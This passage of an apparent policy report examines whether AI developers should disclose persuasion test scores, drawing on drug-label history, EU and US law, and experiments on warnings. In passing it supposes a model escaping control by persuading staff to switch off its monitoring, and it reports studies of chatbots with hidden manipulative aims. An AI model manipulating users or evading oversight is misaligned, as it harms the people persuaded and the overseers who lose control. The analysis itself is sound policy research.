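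The FDA has reversed a boxed warning on another widely used treatment, hormone pills. In the 1990s more than a quarter of American women took oestrogen, alone or with another hormone, partly because they believed it prevented heart disease. Then a study of more than 26,000 women linked the pills to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions fell sharply after the first results in 2002, and the FDA added the boxed warning.

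In November 2025 the agency began removing most of that warning from more than 20 menopause products. HHS, the government department that includes the FDA, explained that the women in the study were 63 on average, more than ten years past the usual age of menopause, and had taken a formulation that is no longer common. *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reports that a newer analysis of the same data found no increased risk of heart problems for women in their 50s who took oestrogen-based drugs, but did find one for women in their 70s.

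One warning had therefore covered groups with different risks. JoAnn Manson, a Harvard doctor whose work had contributed to the original warning, told Perrone that the warning was "one size fits all" and scared everyone away. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, said he could spend half an hour explaining the treatment to a patient, who would then be frightened when she saw the boxed warning. An average persuasion score has the same weakness, since it can hide a strong effect on lonely or confused users.

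The reversal is itself controversial. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, invited a dozen experts instead of convening one of the agency's standing advisory committees. The experts overwhelmingly favoured the therapy, and many of them consulted for drug companies or prescribed the drugs. Makary also claimed wider health benefits than Manson thought the evidence supported. So the new label may exaggerate too, although the agency kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for certain products.

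Companies have since begun to change their labels. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the labels of the latest three patches still warn about heart disease and breast cancer, but elsewhere on the label. Miller's *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action* (2026) reports that demand for patches had risen so much by September 2026 that the FDA was working with manufacturers to relieve shortages. Moving the warnings may have contributed to the rise, but so may the praise from Makary and other officials.

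A regulator that publishes a warning about AI persuasion should probably expect the public to react as much to the warning's prominence as to its content. It should also plan to review the warning. The hormone warning lasted 22 years, and if a chatbot warning took that long to correct, everyone would have stopped using the model long before then.

### How similar are a drug and a chatbot?

A paroxetine tablet made today contains the same molecule as the tablets in the original trials, so the old results still apply to it. A chatbot can change while researchers are testing it, as Gemini did twice during the project by Kowal and colleagues. Because a developer's update could make a persuasion label out of date overnight, the label would need to identify the version tested, and the law would have to specify which updates required a new test. Drug labels can also go out of date, as the hormone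 warning shows, but usually because scientists learn more about the drug.

Drugs also come in measured doses, such as 20 milligrams a day, but conversations have no comparable unit. The number of factual claims may come closest, since it explained most of the variation in how far opinions moved in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a deployer can change that number with one line of instructions, and a user can keep talking for hours. Patients don't always take drugs under trial conditions either. Doctors legally prescribed paroxetine to children, though the FDA had not approved it for them. The label at least gives a doctor a tested dose to start from, and a persuasion label could do something similar by describing the length and style of the tested conversations.

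Antidepressant trials rely on questionnaires, as persuasion experiments do, but a change in score means something different in each. A patient whose depression score improves is better off, whereas someone whose support for a driving charge rises by 5 points is neither better nor worse off. This difference matters more than how the results are recorded. A persuasion score is more like the percentage of alcohol on a bottle of wine, which describes how strong the product is. The harm depends on who uses it and how.

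The paroxetine trials also show how a scale can miss a serious harm. GSK had reviewers examine side-effect reports without knowing who had taken the drug. They found suicide-related events in 3.4% of the young people on paroxetine and 0.9% of those on a placebo. Spielmans and colleagues note that the questions about suicide on the depression scales had shown no difference. AI developers could read transcripts to look for harms that their scales miss, as drug companies read side-effect reports.

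After a drug goes on sale, patients and doctors can report rashes, seizures and other symptoms that trials were too small to detect. People are less likely to report that a chatbot has manipulated them, because successful manipulation often goes unnoticed, as it did with the secretly biased AI advisers. A regulator couldn't rely on complaints to reveal what the first tests had missed, so testing before release would matter more than it does for drugs.

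### Could a deployer play the doctor's part?

Unlike a chatbot, a prescription drug is available only with a doctor's permission. In *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a US federal appeals court called the doctor a "learned intermediary" between the manufacturer and the patient. In most states, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor doesn't also have to warn the patient. The reasoning is that the doctor can understand technical information, knows the patient's history and can choose another drug.

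A deployer might play the same role for a chatbot. A hospital that received the full results of persuasion tests could forbid the model to recommend products, have a nurse check its advice about medicines, or choose a different model. The hospital knows its patients and owes them a legal duty of care. The developer could also give it details that most patients would not understand, such as how the model's persuasion score changed with different instructions.

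Most deployers differ from doctors. A doctor examines each patient before prescribing, while a shop that runs a chatbot may never read the conversations, and it makes more money if the chatbot persuades customers to buy more. Drug companies have tried to influence doctors, but doctors have professional duties to their patients and can lose their licences. A firm that texts voters for a campaign has no such duty to them, and if it learned that one model was unusually persuasive, it would probably buy that model.

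Sometimes there is also no deployer between the developer and the user, as when OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public. Courts have made exceptions for drugs in similar situations. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), a case about a contraceptive implant, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that advertises to patients can't rely on doctors alone to pass on its warnings. The Restatement (Third) also requires a warning to the patient when the manufacturer has reason to know that doctors won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

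Under that test, an AI developer could rely on the hospital but not on the shop or the campaign's texting firm. The shop and the firm could also reduce the risk, but they profit from leaving it in place, so customers and voters would need another source of information.

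## What do AI laws require, and what limits does US law set?

EU law comes closest to requiring developers to disclose how persuasive their models are, because the main way to comply involves testing the most advanced models for harmful manipulation and reporting the results to a regulator. The public gets a summary at most. US state laws on frontier AI cover deaths and property damage on a scale that persuasion would rarely cause. A US law that went further would face free speech and trade secret challenges, and it would be much more likely to survive them if it required developers to describe a test rather than say whether a model is manipulative.

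### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

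The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says that under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI system can count as manipulative even if nobody intended to deceive. The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion", which can appeal to emotions as well as reason but explains what the system is for. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, says the Commission doesn't regard personalised advertising as inherently manipulative.

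A chatbot that openly argues for a driving charge is therefore legal, however persuasive it is, but a health app that used deceptive tactics to get a man to stop taking his heart pills might not be. Test results could be evidence in such a case, but the ban doesn't entitle anyone to see them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that authorities had announced no enforcement action a year after the ban took effect in February 2025.

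*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that since August 2026 chatbots have also had to tell people they are talking to an AI. A voter would then know that a machine was sending the messages, but not how persuasive it was.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't mention persuasion. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has systemic risk.

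The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the details. It nearly treated manipulation less strictly. Fortune reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the final list of four specified risks, which includes harmful manipulation, as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights.

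Appendix 1.4 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A campaign to mislead voters easily fits this definition, but harm to a single user of a companion app probably doesn't.

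A developer that follows the Code has to take six steps:

1. It treats harmful manipulation as a risk of every model the chapter covers. It can't decide that the risk doesn't arise.
2. It evaluates the model before release, looking at what the model can do and what it tends to do.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A word such as "moderate" is enough.
4. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
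5. It gives the European AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, or within 15 business days if it sends an interim report first.
6. It monitors the model after release and updates the report when its conclusions may no longer hold. For its most capable models it normally does so at least every six months.

When developers evaluate a model under the Code, they must try as hard to bring out its abilities as a realistic wrongdoer would, which could mean retraining it to persuade. They must also show that their results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, so OpenAI's old games between chatbots would be hard to defend as the only evidence. But the Code doesn't require an experiment on people or any particular measure, so two companies could both comply and produce results that can't be compared.

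The Model Report must contain every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risk. It must explain how the company ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official reading the report on the invented company's chatbot would learn what the control group did and what instructions the chatbot had.

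Developers normally also have to bring in independent evaluators before release. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days, far longer than AISI and Apollo Research had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After release, some outside evaluators must get free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The public could learn more from these findings than from the companies' own summaries, because outsiders can't buy access to a helpful-only version.

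### Who sees the results?

Developers must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, except where national security law requires redactions. Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article still lets them issue warnings, so the AI Office could alert people to a dangerous model without publishing the developer's tests.

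The Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include a high-level description of the results, but the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. There is a good argument that mitigating manipulation requires some publication, because the people it affects have to resist it. But a company could probably comply by writing that the risk was "moderate", which wouldn't help a hospital choose between two chatbots.

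Deployers don't get much more information about persuasion. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists what the standard documentation form covers, including licences, technical specifications, intended uses, training data and energy consumption, but persuasion results aren't on the list.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains this arrangement as a compromise in which the most sensitive information goes to the smallest audience. It protects developers' methods and gives the regulator the details it needs. But it depends on companies being honest about what is sensitive. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that they can obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic facts about how a system works are trade secrets.

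### Is monitoring after release enough?

OpenAI signed the Code, but its preference for monitoring manipulation after release is hard to reconcile with what the Code asks for:

| What the Code asks for on harmful manipulation | OpenAI's published approach |
|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Monitoring after release may be best |
| An estimate of probability and severity | Given for the other three risks, but still at an early stage for this one |
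| Measurable tiers | None |
| Monitoring after release | Yes |

Taken at face value, OpenAI's approach falls short of the Code, which requires monitoring as well as evaluation. The Code lets developers replace tiers with other criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, but it expressly rules this out for the four specified risks.

OpenAI could point out that its framework is a public summary, so the full version it gives the AI Office may contain more. The Code also accepts another route if the developer demonstrates that it achieves equal or better safety. And the Code isn't the law itself. Article 55 lets developers comply by "alternative adequate means", while the *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. But Article 55 itself requires model evaluation, so OpenAI would still have to explain why it didn't need one for manipulation.

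Another exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The developer has to show that, apart from trivial differences, the new model scores no higher on general benchmarks or on benchmarks for the particular risk. A new flagship model would nearly always fail the first condition. A smaller model might pass both, and its developer could choose a favorable persuasion benchmark, since the nine that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared ranked models very differently.

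OpenAI is right that persuasion tests poorly predict real-world influence, but the Code already allows for this by accepting rough estimates and requiring a margin of safety. Uncertainty is a better reason to use a wide margin than to skip the evaluation. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company's framework explains how its practices align with the Code, and discusses cybersecurity at length but doesn't mention manipulation.

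### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers manipulation. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't listed. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, and he expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that don't sign the Code must still prove that they comply with the Act.

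The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of the reported questions concerned persuasion.

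The AI Office may not have enough staff to check persuasion results closely. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. In an open letter that Uuk describes, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. A developer could make a weak attempt to elicit its model's persuasive ability and report it as its best effort, and the AI Office would have trouble proving otherwise without running its own test.

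### American laws on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and with each new frontier model they must publish a summary of their assessments of "catastrophic risk". The law therefore requires publication where the EU mostly accepts confidential reports. But its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. One incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways:

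- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Persuading millions of people to change their votes doesn't count, because nobody dies and no property is lost. Nor does helping a human swindler, because the swindler is supervising the model. The closest fit is theft, which under the law includes theft by false pretences. A model acting alone that tricked people out of $10,000 each would need more than 100,000 victims in a single incident to pass $1 billion.

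A persuasion test might also be relevant to the third category, since a model could escape control by persuading an employee to switch off its monitoring. But a model's score for changing opinions about a driving charge would be weak evidence of whether it could persuade the developer's staff.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach after amendments in 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar; that law also takes effect in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An audit would make a company's safety claims more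 trustworthy, but it is unlikely to produce a persuasion score unless the company promised one in its framework.

A developer can volunteer more than the definition requires. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation, probably because it has to meet EU as well as California requirements. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty gives a voluntary promise to test persuasion some legal force, but also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

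### Companion chatbots and the federal government

Laws on companion chatbots come closer to addressing the everyday harms of persuasion. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, but not ordinary customer service bots. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must say that it isn't. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Operators must publish their procedures for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

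An operator could comply with all of this without finding out whether its chatbot is good at changing users' minds. An earlier draft would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people chatting, but legislators removed that provision. Texas's 2025 AI law bans systems developed or deployed with the intention of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. It also lets the attorney general demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate a system he or she is investigating.

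The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand unpublished information from a company without accusing it of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. If any of them had measured emotional dependence or influence on young users, the FTC could learn this from their answers. However, federal law restricts what the agency can publish about individual companies. Such studies are also slow, and the FTC took from December 2020 to September 2024 to publish its report after sending similar orders to social media and video companies.

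President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that developers in effect face one, because the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials test models for persuasiveness, and a company that gives officials its own test results hasn't disclosed them to the public.

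The administration has also opposed some state disclosure rules. A December 2025 executive order directed officials to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, and to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge one in court.

### Is a persuasion score "purely factual"?

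The First Amendment protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts are most lenient about compelled disclosure in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since upheld disclosure rules that serve other purposes, such as protecting health.

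*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the disclosures that states can require. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it. The Court said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

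A persuasion score has one advantage over the notice in *NIFLA* because it describes the developer's own product. But a state would need evidence of a real problem. A developer would cite Kalla's finding that covert persuasion barely changed political views over eight weeks. The state could answer with the experiment in which secretly biased AI advisers steered people towards worse choices. That experiment would support a rule about commercial advice better than one about elections.

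A disclosure rule would have more trouble meeting the "uncontroversial" requirement. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how much the wording matters. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the court allowed a rule requiring phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in certain ways might expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), it rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and others disagreed. The court rejected even a version that described this disagreement.

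Compare three statements that a law might require from the invented company:

1. "This chatbot is manipulative."
2. "This chatbot can shift your opinions by 5 points."
3. "In a test of several hundred people, average support for a driving charge was 5 points higher after talking to this chatbot than after a neutral chat."

The first is an opinion about a concept whose definition specialists dispute. The second turns one experiment into a prediction, so a developer could challenge it as the makers of glyphosate challenged the cancer warning. The third only records what happened. Experts may disagree about what the result means for everyday life, but not about whether the company obtained it. A court could still find it misleading if readers took it for a prediction, so the law should let the company add its own explanation.

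*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows the legal risk of disclosure laws that require too much interpretation. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports weren't commercial speech and that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies take positions on politically contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions. A law requiring AI developers to report how often their models spread "extremism" would have much the same problem.

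Developers would also argue that *Zauderer* does not cover system cards because, like X's reports, they are not advertisements. If a court agreed, it could apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. A state could more easily defend a rule requiring developers to include the score in the information they give customers who are choosing a model.

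The legal risk also depends on the test topics. Requiring a developer to publish how well its chatbot argues about abortion would invite a comparison with *NIFLA*. Less controversial topics are legally safer, but a result about driving charges may be a poor guide to how persuasive the model is on the subjects where people most fear manipulation.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment stops the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned data that a pesticide maker had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that the government could owe the company compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. But it owed nothing for disclosing data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure, because the company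 had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell.

Massachusetts tested the limits of this reasoning with a law that made tobacco companies report the additives in each brand, in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it found that this might reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit federal appeals court held that the law was an unconstitutional taking. The companies had spent heavily on keeping their recipes secret, and publication would have destroyed the secrets' value. The judges didn't think that letting the companies keep selling cigarettes in Massachusetts was enough in return.

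A persuasion score is much less like a recipe than the list of additives was. Information isn't a trade secret if competitors can readily obtain it by proper means, and a rival could cheaply run a basic experiment on a released chatbot. The prompts and training methods that produced the score are more like a recipe, because a rival or a propagandist could use them to make their own model more persuasive. A law would be safer if it required developers to disclose the score and a general description of the test but let them withhold the exact training method. SB 53 already allows companies to redact trade secrets from what they publish, though they must describe and justify the redactions.

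xAI is testing these arguments against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The company sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. The ruling wasn't a final decision on whether the law is constitutional, but it suggests that a developer can't defeat a disclosure rule just by saying that something valuable might come out.

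### Would a confidential report be safer?

A confidential report to a regulator avoids most of the trade secret problem, because rivals don't see it. The tobacco companies in *Reilly* did not object to giving the federal government ingredient lists that it would keep secret. Confidentiality does less to answer free speech objections. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to confidentially give the state the names of their major donors. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online, and it had rarely used the information to detect fraud.

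That case depended on the donors' freedom of association, which a persuasion test doesn't involve. In a closer case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give those reports to the state on request. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports went only to the government, because companies had to give opinions about what content was harmful.

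| What the law requires | Free speech risk | Trade secret risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the result and a general description of the test | Moderate | Low for a released model |
| Publish the exact prompts and training methods | Moderate | High |
| Publish a judgement on whether the model is manipulative | High | Low |
| Give a regulator the results and methods in confidence | Low | Low, if the regulator can keep them secret |
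| Give a regulator an opinion on which content is harmful | High | Low |

Both rules that require a judgement are legally risky, whoever receives it. The EU's Model Report requires many judgements, including why the developer considers the risk acceptable, so an American state that copied the whole report would invite a legal challenge. Copying only the parts about how the developer ran each test and what the results were would be much less risky.

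## How could publishing the results do harm?

Publishing the prompts and training methods could help swindlers and propagandists more than publishing a model's persuasiveness score, which would add little to the rankings researchers already publish. A score might also reassure people who ought to be careful. Some warnings do protect people, but they work by explaining what a chatbot is trying to do, which people can't learn from a score. Developers might also make their models less informative to lower their scores.

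### Would a score help people misuse a model?

A ranking of models by persuasiveness might be meant to protect the public, but a swindler could use it to find the model best at talking people out of their savings. Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an "information hazard", which is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it.

*Types of information hazards*, a summary of Nick Bostrom's categories, separates data hazards from attention hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already known. The prompts and training data that make a model more persuasive are a data hazard, though a far milder one than a pathogen's sequence. A persuasiveness score for a model already on sale is mostly an attention hazard, since anyone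 can buy access and test it.

Researchers have already ranked several models by persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four developers in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who agreed with it about the minimum wage by 16.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 raised it by 10.7. Only one conversation in that experiment involved a refusal.

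A campaign that read the ranking would gain something by choosing Claude over Grok, but not much. If it texted 100,000 voters and 1.7% replied, as in the American campaign that Tadepalli describes, the better model would win over about 100 more people:

1,700 × (0.167 − 0.107) = 102

That assumes everyone who replied stayed for a full conversation. A scammer might care more about the difference, because one extra victim can be worth thousands of dollars.

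The ranking also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to persuade with information. The table shows how far each model raised the share of people on its side, in percentage points, across the minimum wage and a question about immigrants' college fees:

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
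| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with one prompt and last with the other. The figures behind these rankings are uncertain by roughly 5 to 11 points in either direction, but the older GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the larger first experiment. Other researchers have found smaller differences between models. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had five models promote books to shoppers and found no significant difference between them. Hölbling and colleagues found none between families of older models either, though they had only a dozen comparisons.

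A developer's score would still give scammers some new information, because outsiders usually publish their rankings months after a model's release, whereas the developer could publish on the first day. But scammers could also learn how persuasive the model is by trying it on a few victims.

Published methods are easier to reuse. For example, Chen and colleagues took their instruction to use information, word for word, from Hackenburg's study of 19 models. The instruction seems to have backfired with GPT-5, so a method that works on one model may not work on another. Training methods are more worrying, since post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% in Hackenburg's study.

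Researchers who publish such findings also have to judge whether doing so could cause harm. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of how an assistant's design affects trust, acknowledges that developers could use its results to weaken people's trust in experts. It argues that the results add little to what developers can already do, because an assistant with no special design persuaded people at least as well as the tailored versions.

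Results about who is easy to persuade are the hardest case. An average score hides the effect on lonely or confused users, which is a good reason to publish separate figures for them. But a swindler who read that a certain appeal works especially well on recently widowed people would know whom to approach and what to say. That would help him much more than knowing that one model scores 13 and another 11.

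### Do warnings protect people?

A disclosure could also be useless if knowing about a chatbot's persuasive powers doesn't make people harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made no detectable difference, although nearly everyone who saw it believed it.

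The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is better evidence than some earlier experiments that seemed to show that labels work. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one such earlier experiment, in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But people can think less of an argument and still change their minds because of it.

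Four papers from 2026 tested labels or warnings in live conversations:

- Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was campaigning for a policy. One group saw a label saying it was an AI. Another saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including an order to hide its goal.
- *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate.
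- Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the screen pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation.
- Salvi and colleagues warned some of their shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked those books "Sponsored".

| What people learned | Effect without the disclosure | Effect with it |
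|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | 8.4 points | About half as much |
| Which tactics the chatbot was using | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Which books were sponsored | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5%, not a significant difference |

The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment probably failed because 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI even without it. The EU's new rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI may therefore do little to reduce persuasion, at least where the chatbot isn't presented as human.

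Telling people about the chatbot's aim worked much better. This fits older research on forewarning, or telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, cite an earlier review's conclusion that a warning of persuasive intent usually makes people resist, while a warning that gives the topic and the speaker's position can make them more or less open to the message.

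Salvi and colleagues suggest that their shoppers noticed the "Sponsored" label without realising that the chatbots' descriptions were slanted. The chatbots mostly persuaded people by adding caveats about the other books or describing them flatly. The shoppers may also have had little reason to resist, since a sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other.

None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people a model's persuasiveness score. The closest test was of the general warning, which, like a score, describes what AI can do rather than what a particular chatbot is trying to do. A score might therefore help if people saw it on the screen just before a conversation, but few people read a system card before replying to a campaign's text message. The developer also can't know what instructions the campaign will give the model, so only the campaign could provide the warning that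 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested.

People don't always act on what they know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. A persuasiveness score that doesn't change people's behavior does no direct harm, but it could do harm indirectly if legislators treated it as protection and didn't require anything better.

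### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Research on conflicts of interest suggests that an honest disclosure can leave people worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even after the adviser discloses the bias, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. An adviser may feel free to exaggerate after giving fair warning, or may do so to make up for the listener's doubts. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied both motives in further experiments.

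A jar of coins shows how the two effects combine. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, describe an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of such jars and had a reason to make one jar seem more valuable. Suppose that the jar holds $20:

| | Adviser's estimate | Client's discount | Client's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser says nothing about the conflict | $25 | $2 | $23 |
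| Adviser discloses the conflict | $30 | $5 | $25 |

In this invented example, the client becomes more sceptical after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the adviser's added exaggeration, so the client ends up further from the truth.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. A patient whose doctor discloses earning a fee from a treatment may trust the doctor less but worry that refusing would look like an accusation. Smith and colleagues mention this as one reason disclosure alone may not protect people. The pressure is weaker when patients learn about the fee from someone else.

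Most of this applies poorly to a chatbot, which has no fee to lose. The developer would disclose its score, rather than the chatbot doing so during a conversation. Salvi and colleagues also found that labelling sponsored books hardly changed how the models promoted them, so the models did not exaggerate more when customers had been warned.

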